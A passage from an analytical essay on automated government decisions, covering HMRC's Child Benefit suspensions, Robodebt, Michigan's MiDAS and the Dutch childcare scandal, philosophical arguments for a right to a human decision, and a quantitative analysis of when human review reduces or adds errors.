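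HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that staff had made each suspension manually. That may well be true, but the early checks that remained before payments stopped were mostly administrative. They removed people who had died, worked abroad for the government, no longer received Child Benefit or were already under investigation. These exclusions accounted for only 5% of the matches. None of the checks covered where an ordinary claimant was living, which was the only thing in dispute. An employee who suspends a payment on this basis would probably fail the tests of meaningful human involvement, because she has no information that could lead her to a different decision.

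In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed payments to 17,048 of 23,794 claimants, or 71%, by the end of December (Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). HMRC corrected its figures in March after finding recording errors, and a September letter from its chief executive, Marks (2026), gives 12,800 eligible claimants for December. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of the people whose payments it suspended, or about 60%, were entitled to the money and that 9,300, or 39%, were not.

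Neither total is exact. Once the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, so some of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. The process also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of the 9,300 may have been living in the UK but not opened the letter. The number of claimants counted as ineligible has fallen by about 300 since February, while HMRC was reconsidering some of its decisions.

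HMRC apologised, restored the payments and backdated them. By April it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each. It estimates that the exercise saved £60 million.

### How one mistake reached thousands of people

Until mid-September 2025, HMRC opened fewer than 500 enquiries a week. It then increased the number to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. Parents had a month to reply, so they were still sending in evidence about the September suspensions while HMRC made thousands more. HMRC noticed the problem around mid-October. In the two weeks from 13 October, it opened almost 10,000 enquiries, about 40% of the total.

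An official who misunderstood the travel data would repeat the mistake in every case she handled, but she might handle only 50 a week, and a colleague might understand the data better. When HMRC applies one rule to everyone, nobody decides other cases differently, and the error continues until someone changes the rule. Evidence of the error arrives late if people have to post their bank statements first.

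It also matters whether the output takes effect before or after the check. HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with several changes, including giving parents a month to respond before it suspends payments. By late July it had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of the claimants ineligible, up from 39%. Slightly more than half were still entitled to the benefit, but a parent who answers in time now keeps her money while HMRC considers the evidence.

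In all three programmes, the operator treated a mismatch as sufficient evidence and left the claimant to disprove it. This reversed the burden of proof, since one would normally expect an agency that alleges an overpayment to prove it. HMRC asked parents for tickets from their return journey, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor, but families who had never left the country had no return tickets to send.

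The operators often had better evidence or could easily have got it. HMRC held the payroll records, and the Australian agency could have asked employers for payslips. Making claimants collect the evidence saves the operator money, but someone still has to do the work. If each of the 14,400 eligible British parents spent five hours collecting documents, they spent 72,000 hours in total, about a year's work for 42 full-time employees. HMRC also had to answer more than 22,500 telephone calls.

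Failing to reply then counted against the claimant. Some people who don't reply have emigrated or committed fraud, but others have moved house, are ill or can't face 73 questions. A process that treats them all alike will be hardest on people who are bad at dealing with letters, many of whom need the money most.

### The officials in the Dutch childcare scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare allowance fraud and demanded the money back, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

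Software helped to decide whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. High-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. This is version (a) of the benefits example, except that the official received no explanation of the score.

The officials then applied a harsh rule. Suppose a parent received €10,000 for a year's childcare and should have paid €800 herself, but could show that she had paid only €600. The authority would demand back the whole €10,000, rather than an amount that reflected the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019.

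Having officials involved helped less than one might hope. They didn't know why the model had selected someone, so they couldn't easily conclude that the selection was wrong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small gap in a parent's paperwork had the same consequence as a large fraud, and an official who saw that the result was absurd had little room to avoid it. Officials also made mass decisions without a model. In one investigation, which the national ombudsman criticised in 2017, they stopped the allowances of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency.

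At least one official saw the problem. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 internal memo that it had treated parents in that investigation wrongly and should compensate them. Software that calculates repayments could not have done this. But her managers did not follow her advice, and the parents waited years for compensation. A person who notices an injustice can help only if she, or someone who listens to her, has the authority to stop it.

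### How much a person would have helped

Robodebt's main fault was its rule of calculating debts from averaged income. If an officer had signed off on each debt, the woman in the example would still have been charged A$5,525, and the debt would still have been unlawful. If the officer had asked her former employer for payslips, the debt would have been zero. Removing people from the process did harm mainly because it removed the investigation they used to carry out.

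Michigan's fraud cases allow a rough comparison between decisions made with and without staff. Besides the cases that MiDAS decided alone, the computer identified about 28,000 in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). That is about half the error rate of the fully automatic cases, but still high. We can't attribute the whole difference to the staff, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

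Most of these reversals (72%, or about 4,950 cases) happened because the agency had averaged quarterly wages. If a man earns US$6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and is unemployed for the other seven, averaging shows him earning about US$460 in every week. Robodebt made the same mistake without staff involvement, but in these cases staff were involved and let it through.

A fault in importing data also often left MiDAS without all the information it needed, according to records that the Detroit Free Press obtained and that Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes. A reviewer who saw only the imported data would have lacked the same information.

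For Britain, we can estimate how much the missing payroll check mattered. The auditors compared the pilot with the first rollout, using HMRC's figures as of April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527, before payments stopped | 5,327, after payments stopped |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
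| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

In the rollout, HMRC stopped the payments of 14,156 people whom it later cleared, 59% of everyone it suspended. If it had run the payroll check first, it would have spared 5,327 of them. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments and made up about 48% of the suspensions. Even in the pilot, with experienced staff doing the check, 39% of the people whose payments stopped turned out to be eligible.

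This suggests that removing the check caused somewhat more than a third of the wrongful suspensions. The rest would have happened anyway, because the travel data were unreliable and HMRC suspended people before making enquiries. The estimate is approximate because the check HMRC eventually ran was simpler than the pilot's and tended to favour claimants. The payroll records also don't cover the self-employed, so even a very good check would have missed some people.

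The effect of bad data was clearest in Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants and confirmed 744 of them, or 90%, as eligible. An employee who had thought about how people in Belfast travel might have predicted this. Changing the selection rule before the rollout would have done more good than reviewing the 826 files afterwards. HMRC has since excluded Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland from selection.

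### Payments that continue by themselves

Most automated decisions in public administration attract no attention. Child Benefit payments, unlike the suspensions, are a good example. HMRC checks a claim when a child is born and may then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. Meanwhile, its systems keep paying without anyone deciding each time that the family should get the money.

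The evidence that this works is fairly good. HMRC checks a sample of claims and estimates that it loses 2% of spending, or £270 million a year, to overpayments from fraud and error. Most of that comes from people who haven't reported a change, such as a teenager leaving school, rather than from miscalculation. The 2% covers only overpayments, so we would need a separate estimate to know how many families get too little.

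It helps that the rules are fairly simple and that the payment continues unless something happens, so a mistake doesn't usually leave the family without money while somebody investigates. The one important automatic stop comes after a child reaches 16, when parents have to confirm each year that she is staying in education or the payments end. Here too HMRC acts when it gets no reply, but it asks about something that parents know and can answer easily.

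HMRC also says it receives few complaints about its Child Benefit compliance work, but that is much weaker evidence than the estimate of overpayments. Overpaid families, like the overpaid Dutch students, are unlikely to complain, and people who get too little may not know how. In the autumn of 2025, while HMRC was stopping payments to more than 14,000 eligible families, complaints about Child Benefit did not increase.

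## Whether people are owed a decision by a human being

Better evidence would have spared most of the people harmed in Australia, Michigan and Britain, whether or not an official took part. But suppose the overpayment detector in the benefits example always cut payments by the amount the law required. Would a claimant still have grounds to complain that no person had made the decision?

Writers who think people might be owed a decision by a human being have appealed to dignity, individual justice, discretion and answerability. The arguments from dignity and answerability would give a person grounds for complaint even if the system never made a mistake. The arguments from individual justice and discretion cast doubt on whether a system could be free of mistakes, since the right result may depend on something it doesn't record, or on a willingness to bend the rule.

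Human involvement in designing a system can't satisfy a claim to a human decision, since every system has human designers. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that the right has content only if it requires a person to exercise judgement after the system has classified the particular individual. Huq goes on to reject the right altogether.

### Dignity

Laid out in steps, the argument from dignity is this:

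1. A person can understand reasons, offer reasons of her own and act on them. To respect her dignity is to deal with her as someone who can.
2. A machine can't deal with anyone in that way, because it only processes data about her.
3. So an operator that leaves a serious decision about her to a machine treats her as an object.

In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) object to an economy that reduces people to data points. They want limits on automation, including a ban on some high-stakes uses even where the person has nominally consented.

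Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the law should respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons and decide what to do. He writes about replacing judges, so his argument applies to benefits officers and lenders only by analogy. He takes an example from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats free citizens listens to them, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until they agree. The doctor who treats slaves hurries from one to the next, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the free patient has taken part in her own cure. Tasioulas thinks a system trained on a mass of past cases resembles the slaves' doctor.

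One objection is that "dignity" is too vague to support these arguments. Huq cites a 2011 survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses. The reply is that Tasioulas's version is specific enough to apply, because we can ask whether the claimant had a chance to put her case and whether she could understand the answer.

Huq raises the more serious objection that a human decision in a mass system may mean that a powerful stranger goes through someone's failings, ranks her in a few moments and perhaps takes a dislike to her. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A claimant whose debt comes from her husband's gambling may well prefer a form to an interview. Tasioulas replies that a human process at least offers the possibility of explanation and dialogue, so people can hope for it. That possibility is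 worth little to a claimant whose officer has 50 files to finish by five o'clock, but it gives her a standard to appeal to, because she can complain that the officer didn't listen.

The conclusion that the operator treats her as an object is the weakest step. Huq mentions a 2006 case in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane, partly because the state would be treating people as objects. An automatic reduction in a benefit is very different from that. The agency, not the detector, treats the claimant well or badly. An agency that publishes its rules, explains each reduction and answers the telephone may show her more respect than one whose officers decide everything themselves and explain nothing. So the argument supports a right to a hearing and an intelligible answer, but it is much less clear that a person must make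 the initial decision.

### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. We can reconstruct the reasoning as four claims:

- A rule or a model works from features that somebody chose in advance or that past cases contained.
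- Some people have a relevant feature that isn't among them.
- Only a person can notice such a feature and give it the right weight.
- Justice requires a decision that takes account of everything relevant in the person's own case.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the law's traditional effort to understand the individual closely with predictions that take their authority from whole populations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, and that this changes the decision itself. For example, a landlord who relies on a program's count of a tenant's missed payments no longer considers whether she is making an honest effort to pay.

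If a system lacks a relevant feature, the obvious response is to add it. Huq points out that software can use any information that is reasonably available, and that people generalise too. An officer who disbelieves a claimant because her story resembles ten false ones is comparing her with previous cases. Huq seems right, which means that hardly any human decision meets Binns's standard taken literally. A weaker version still holds, because an officer can see that a fact matters even though nobody foresaw it, such as when a claimant writes that her employer has reported two people's wages under one reference number.

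People may no longer be the only ones who can do that, since a language model can read the claimant's letter and pick out the problem with the reference number. That leaves the question of whether a fact the rule-makers never considered should change the result. A model may well propose a sensible answer, but if the agency simply adopts it, the model's output settles a policy question that no one with the authority to settle it has considered. This argument for human judgement rests on authority, so it doesn't weaken as the software gets better.

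The claim that justice requires attention to everything relevant in the individual case is also open to doubt, because governments routinely act on population-wide evidence. They require even careful drivers to wear seat belts. Huq asks why the same kind of evidence shouldn't be good enough for predictions about individuals, such as those used in bail decisions.

He does accept that predicting what someone will do differs from establishing what she has done. Suppose that 95% of claimants with a certain pattern of bank payments are hiding income, and an agency finds a woman guilty of fraud because her account shows the pattern. Her account would have shown the same pattern if she had been honest, but her payslips would have been different. Punishing people for the pattern also gives them no reason to be honest, since honesty wouldn't protect them from punishment.

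This is a good reason to be stricter about fraud findings than about credit scores. But Huq denies that it supports a right to a human decision, and he seems correct. The woman has a claim to be judged on evidence about herself. A program can do that if the agency gives it her payslips, while an officer can still rely on a stereotype.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) takes this further by turning individual justice into a test of the rule. It proposes considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its results are, and how much harm it could do to that person. A rule that is right nine times in ten may be acceptable for sending reminder letters but not for stopping payments. This test would rule out some automated decisions without requiring human involvement in all the others.

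### Discretion and mercy

A good official sometimes declines to apply a rule, and lawyers distinguish two reasons for doing so. Equity means departing from a rule because it would cause an injustice in circumstances that its makers didn't foresee. Mercy means treating someone leniently out of compassion, even though the rule fits the case. A parent who must repay €10,000 because of a €200 gap in her paperwork can appeal to equity, while a dying man who really was overpaid €1,200 can only ask for mercy. If software applies the rule every time, neither of them can ask anyone to make an exception.

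Not everyone agrees that officials should have this freedom. Kant thought that judges should not consider equity, and that sparing offenders was, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice. Tasioulas notes that philosophers as different as Bentham and Hegel broadly shared his suspicion. A practical worry is that an official who may bend the rules can do so for people she likes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. According to Huq, differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities.

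Tasioulas replies that a departure from the rule isn't arbitrary if there is an objective reason for it and officials reliably recognise such reasons. The second condition is demanding. Wider differences between judges make it hard to believe that they were all responding to the same reasons, though they don't prove that the new sentences were worse.

Huq also doubts that mercy can be the basis of a right, since nobody is entitled to it. Nobody is, but a person may still be entitled to ask for it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, yet a state that abolished pardons would take something away from her. Likewise, the dying man could have a claim to put his request to a person with the power to grant it, even if that person did not calculate the overpayment.

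Software could show leniency to some extent, because rules can provide for it. Tasioulas gives the example of sentencing guidelines that count repentance in an offender's favour. An agency could similarly program its system to cancel the debts of anyone with a terminal illness. That rule would not help someone who gave up work last month to look after a dying relative, unless the agency had thought to include carers.

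The law may also leave no room for leniency. Legislators often choose a fixed rule to keep other considerations out, and then, as Huq says, it is unclear why a new fact should matter, whoever hears it. If we want the benefits of discretion, we have to give officials discretion. Having an official apply a rigid rule doesn't do that, as the Dutch childcare scandal showed.

### Answerability

When a decision goes badly for someone, she may want a person who will admit to having made it and give their reasons. According to the argument from answerability, she is entitled to such a person, but a machine can't be one, and if a machine made this particular decision, nobody else did.

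Whether a person is entitled to someone who answers for the decision depends on whether process matters apart from results. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks it doesn't. He proposes that an AI system could replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as the judges' opinions. Tasioulas answers with the example of choosing a partner. Most of us would want to make this choice ourselves even if our parents, or a government data analyst, would choose better. People also want a court hearing when they expect to lose, which is hard to explain if they care only about the verdict.

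Tasioulas's example shows that results aren't all that matters. It fits the claimant's situation less exactly, since she doesn't get to make the decision in either case. She might value the judge considering her arguments and standing behind the ruling, even if she thinks the ruling is wrong.

Tasioulas says that a judge who stands behind her ruling commits to following the law, to making her decisions fit it, and to this decision as the right one under it. Current systems, on his account, can't stand behind a ruling because they can't weigh up whether to commit to anything. They may also give reasons that had nothing to do with the result. He describes an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow. A benefits system might flag a woman for a reduction because of her postcode, while a separate program writes her a fluent letter about her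 income. Even if the letter gave a good reason for the reduction, she would be arguing against something that hadn't caused it.

People may be no better than software at explaining their decisions. Huq argues that other people's minds are black boxes too, and Tasioulas accepts that judges' explanations may sometimes be rationalisations after the event. Software can have an advantage, since an expert can run the same case again with a different postcode, which nobody can do with an official. But this only helps to find out why the system produced the result, and doesn't provide a person who is answerable for it.

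The people behind an automated system may be able to take responsibility for its decisions, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines they sometimes can't. He called this problem the responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. If a machine learns from experience, neither may be able to predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to blame them. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, so nobody is responsible.

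Critics reply that the operator, the designers and the officials who authorised the system remain answerable for it. Whether they are right depends partly on which kind of responsibility we mean:

- **Causal responsibility** belongs to whatever contributed to the outcome. If the detector wrongly cuts a payment, the causes include the software, the employer who sent in a wrong figure and the manager who switched the system on. Some of them may have done nothing wrong.
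- **Moral responsibility** is about who deserves blame, and depends on what people knew, what they should have found out and what they could have done.
- **Legal responsibility** is about who must put things right or pay. The law can assign it without finding anyone at fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

Matthias's gap is mainly a gap in moral responsibility. He thought it threatened legal liability as well, but a legislature can close that part by making the operator liable. Suppose the detector learns to flag people with two jobs, and nobody at the agency realises. If the agency never tested it on such people, we can blame those who skipped the tests. If the agency tested it carefully and the fault was unforeseeable, there may be nobody to blame. But the same is true when a careful officer believes an expertly forged document, and we don't usually conclude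 from this that officers should stop deciding cases.

Fixed rules leave even less of a gap. Anyone at the Australian welfare agency could have worked out what Robodebt's averaging formula would do to a person with irregular earnings.

Tasioulas agrees that officials are still responsible for the system as a whole, but he says the claimant has lost someone who answers directly to her for this decision. A minister can explain why the agency bought the detector, but not why the detector cut this woman's payment in March. That is a real loss, but an official could take on this responsibility later by reading the claimant's file and either adopting the decision as their own or reversing it. This would count for little unless the official was prepared to change the decision.

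Requiring a human in every decision could even make officials less answerable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such requirements let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their systems do. He would make an agency justify its use of an algorithm and obtain public approval before adopting it. That would make the agency more answerable for the system as a whole, but it wouldn't give a claimant anyone to answer for her own case.

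### Huq's case for better machines

Huq doubts that people are owed a human decision, but he begins with a case that seems to show they need one. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused housing assistance. The error came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into it.

Huq thinks this is the wrong conclusion to draw from one case. We should compare all the mistakes that each process makes, including the ones human officials make when no conscientious colleague is around. In his view, where a person and a machine-learning tool can both do a task, the tool will often make fewer errors. He cites an estimate that automated forecasts could halve the rate of repeat offending among people released after arrest for domestic violence, from 20% to 10%. (This was an estimate of what would happen if forecasts replaced judges'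 decisions, and he acknowledges that others doubt whether anyone can predict individual violence.)

Human decision-makers can be very inconsistent. In a study of American asylum cases, which Tasioulas discusses, one judge granted 5% of applications and another granted 88%. The cases were assigned at random, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call such unwanted variation "noise". Some of it comes from differences between judges, and some from the same judge deciding differently on different days, for instance after her football team has lost. An algorithm with unchanged code has no noise, though Sunstein accepts that it may be consistently wrong.

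Prejudice is a separate problem from noise, because a prejudiced official can be consistent. A system trained on her decisions may learn the prejudice, but Huq argues that it is easier to correct one program centrally than to reform thousands of officials. That is true if someone is looking for the prejudice and has the power to fix it. Otherwise the program applies the prejudice to everyone, as the Dutch childcare risk model did with citizenship.

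Human decisions also take time. Tasioulas reports backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Suppose a disability office receives 10,000 claims a month and its officers can decide 8,000. After a year, 24,000 people are waiting. Some of them will be living on borrowed money, and an attentive officer won't undo the wait. If software could safely grant the simplest third of the claims, the officers could handle the rest and start clearing the backlog. A right to a human decision in every case would rule this out, which makes the right hard to defend as a benefit to the people waiting.

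Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data, and must meet the usual performance standards in its field. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Auditors and courts would examine the system as a whole, since correcting one person's result can leave the fault in place for everyone else. Individual appeals also tend to favour people who know how to use them. An essay in Psyche describes a hypothetical case in which parents, most of them wealthy, challenge their children's low but correct grades and introduce errors by persuading human markers to raise them.

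Huq would exclude from automation decisions for which there isn't enough data, decisions with no measurable outcome to predict, and decisions that involve ethical judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also stresses that he isn't proposing an immediate or wholesale replacement of officials. His exclusions cover a lot. For example, an official deciding whether a claimant made a "reasonable effort" to find work is making an ethical judgement, at least in part. Huq therefore disagrees with defenders of human judgement less than his conclusion suggests.

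One weakness of his alternative is that good test results don't guarantee good treatment. An agency could use a well-calibrated detector and still never open the letters people send it. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, which depends on the organisation that uses it.

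The other weakness is that the right would have given Catherine Taylor little. If an audit had found that the background check was right 98% of the time, she would have learned that the system was excellent and that she was in the other 2%. Huq says that an error isn't automatically a legal or moral wrong, and points out that criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. Taylor may have been unlucky to be in the 2%, but luck doesn't explain a refusal to correct the error once she has shown that the record belongs to someone else. So people seem to have a claim to correction in their own case as well as to a good system.

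### What people think of automated decisions

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, participants read short descriptions of government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The process had four versions: a person with full discretion, a machine's prediction with a lot of human involvement, a prediction with little human involvement, and a machine alone. Participants rated the machine alone least fair and the prediction with a lot of human involvement most fair, ahead of the person deciding unaided. Their beliefs about accuracy partly explained the differences, so some participants may have objected to the mistakes they expected.

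Some people's objections go deeper. In a study by Binns et al. (2018), which Huq quotes, some participants thought it unfair for a system to make an important decision from past data at all. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who has worked with criminal offenders, says they prefer a human judge even knowing that the judge might make more errors. Hers is an observation from experience, without a sample size or a comparison group. But offenders know what it is like to receive a sentence, whereas participants in a study of imaginary cases have nothing at stake. (Dhami herself would rather have the algorithm.)

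Surveys on related topics should be interpreted carefully. Huq mentions one from 2018 in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. This may have little bearing on automation, because virtual care can be a video call with a human doctor.

Even if a large, well-designed study found that 80% of benefit claimants were happy with automated decisions, we still wouldn't know whether the other 20% had a legitimate complaint, or whether the 80% were right to be happy, since people get used to things. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children. That would end the complaints without showing that they were mistaken. People may also accept poor treatment because they have never had better, as Plato's slaves may have accepted their doctor.

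Public disapproval of automated decisions doesn't settle whether people are owed a human one. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer. Any complaint residents had about the tool had to be weighed against the defective pipes that stayed in the ground.

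Some research suggests that people are more willing to accept a decision if they think the procedure was fair, though other researchers have challenged this. An agency may therefore have a good practical reason to involve a person even where it doesn't owe anyone a human decision.

### Four decisions

A lender's software approves a woman's car loan in ten seconds. If leaving a decision to a machine treats the person as an object, this approval treats her as one, but few people would think the lender has wronged her. This suggests that in other cases people object to suffering a loss without a hearing, rather than to the use of a machine. Approvals can still do harm, since she may be unable to afford the repayments, and if the software were allocating a council flat, approving her would mean turning down somebody else.

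A camera records a car at 68 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and a computer sends the driver a fine. She could have known the limit, and the rule hardly depends on anything else about her, so a machine can apply it well. If she has a good excuse, such as an injured passenger, a police officer checking the photograph wouldn't see it, so somebody has to ask her or read her reply. In this case, a hearing after the fine gives her nearly everything the four arguments can justify.

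A decision to refuse asylum may depend on whether the applicant's account is believable and how much danger she would face at home. If the refusal is wrong, she may die. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter, and she has a strong claim to a person who will listen and answer for the result. Huq's own exclusions also support a human decision here. States often don't know what happened to the people they sent back, so there is little reliable outcome data to learn from. A model trained on past decisions would learn from the judge who granted 5% as well as the one who granted 88%. It would treat everyone consistently, but at a level of strictness that nobody had shown to be right. The applicant seems to be owed a human decision from the start, but that isn't enough, because she is also owed a judge who doesn't refuse 95% of applicants.

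Suppose that officials get 8% of 10,000 benefit decisions wrong, and a system gets 5% wrong. Using the system would mean 300 fewer errors. But we should ask who determined which decisions were wrong. If a panel of senior officials did, the figures show that the system agrees with senior officials more often than junior officials do. That is fairly convincing evidence of accuracy in calculating an overpayment, but less so in judging "reasonable effort", where the senior officials may share a mistaken view.

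If the figures are sound, requiring officials to decide would mean 300 more wrong decisions a year. Tasioulas says we have to weigh process against better results in each context. One way to do this is to let the claimant choose. Like Dhami's offenders, she may prefer a person and accept a higher risk of error. It seems reasonable to respect that choice when she bears the risk herself, as she largely does with her own benefit claim. But in a bail decision, an extra error may harm someone the defendant goes on to attack, and that person had no say in who decided.

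## What a human reviewer is meant to add, and what studies find

If an agency's officials get 8% of cases wrong and a system gets 5% wrong, the agency can have the system propose a result and an official review it, in the hope that the two together will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Experiments suggest that this often fails. Whether it works depends on what the official is meant to do and on what information and time she has.

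### Jobs for the person in the loop

Lawmakers often require a person in the loop without working out what she should do there, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). She might have any of these jobs:

- **Correcting errors.** The detector has counted one month's wages twice, and the officer notices.
- **Handling unusual cases.** The output would be right for most people but is wrong for this one. Software might rate the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will adjust the estimate.
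- **Giving reasons.** The officer tells the claimant why her payment fell, so that she can decide whether to accept it.
- **Preserving dignity.** The claimant deals with someone who can listen to her.
- **Bearing responsibility.** Somebody answers for the decision.
- **Slowing the process.** Officers who must sign every reduction can't send out 10,000 in an afternoon, so a fault in the detector has less time to spread.

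Crootof and colleagues count nine roles, treating the first two as one. The other four are taking over when the system breaks down, helping people use it, keeping someone employed, and showing that the operator has done something about the risks of automation. They suspect many people in the loop are there for the last reason.

These jobs require different powers. An officer can correct errors only if she can change the result. To give honest reasons for the result, she has to understand how the detector produced it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. An officer who is there only to take the blame doesn't need to do anything.

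So an arrangement that helps officers do one job may hinder them in another. If the agency wants officers to explain reductions to claimants, it should show them the detector's output and the figures behind it. If it wants them to catch mistakes, it may do better to hide the output until they have made their own calculation. People who see a suggested answer before forming a view are more likely to agree with it, which Mitchell and colleagues list as anchoring bias. Slowing the process limits the damage from a bad rule but keeps people waiting for benefits they are owed. And if officers treat too many cases as unusual, the agency loses the consistency it bought the software for.

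Holding reviewers responsible for their decisions can also get in the way of correcting errors. If managers reprimand an officer whenever she wrongly restores a payment, but never hear about the wrongful reductions she lets through, she will soon learn to approve whatever reductions the system makes.

Even an officer who corrects errors well may do little for the claimant's dignity. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that writers on oversight focus on how well the judge, doctor or caseworker thinks, and neglect whether the person affected can understand, question and change the decision. An officer could correct all of the detector's mistakes without any claimant knowing she was involved.

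### The moral crumple zone

It may be fair to hold a reviewer responsible for the final decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who lack these things can be blamed anyway. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the system's reputation, and with it the people who designed, bought or managed it.

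One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and more cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

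Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse. But the plant's managers had known about trouble with that pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and the plant's designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the way officers had investigated. The chief called the work sloppy and said that a detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who relies on such a match is careless, but someone more senior decided to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

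In Matthias's responsibility gap, discussed in the last section, nobody deserves the blame. In a moral crumple zone, one person gets the blame that another deserves. The benefits officer with nine minutes for a 45-minute check is in this position. If one of her files turns out badly, her manager can produce her signature, and it will take some effort to show that the manager also set the staffing level.

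*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against this sort of scapegoating, on the grounds that many failures result from technical design choices the reviewer does not control. The legal tests of meaningful involvement could help assign blame. If a reviewer had too little time or information for her involvement to count under them, it is hard to see how she could be most at fault.

### How review can add errors

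Of all the jobs, correcting errors is the easiest to measure. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of these, but also overturns a share *f* of the outputs that were right. The errors that remain are those she missed plus those she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the detector proposes 10,000 reductions and 5% of them are wrong. Officers cancel 30% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. They cancel 150 of the 500 wrong reductions, which leaves 350, but they also cancel 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. That makes 540 errors, so the review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

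Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds, which means that *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Dividing both sides by *ef* gives the break-even condition:

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the right-hand side is 19. The officers must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong reduction as a correct one. In the example they are 15 times as likely, which is good but not enough.

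| System's error rate | How many times likelier she must be to overturn a wrong output | Error rate after review, if *c* = 30% and *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 36% |
| 20% | 4 | 15.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.7% |

The same officers greatly reduce the errors of a bad system but more than double those of a very good one. With these values of *c* and *f*, review reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above 6.25%. If a vendor improves its software from 10% errors to 4%, a useful review can become harmful even though the officers work exactly as before. At the other extreme, Michigan's agency judged 93% of the automatic fraud findings in one review to be wrong, so even overturning those findings at random would have reduced errors.

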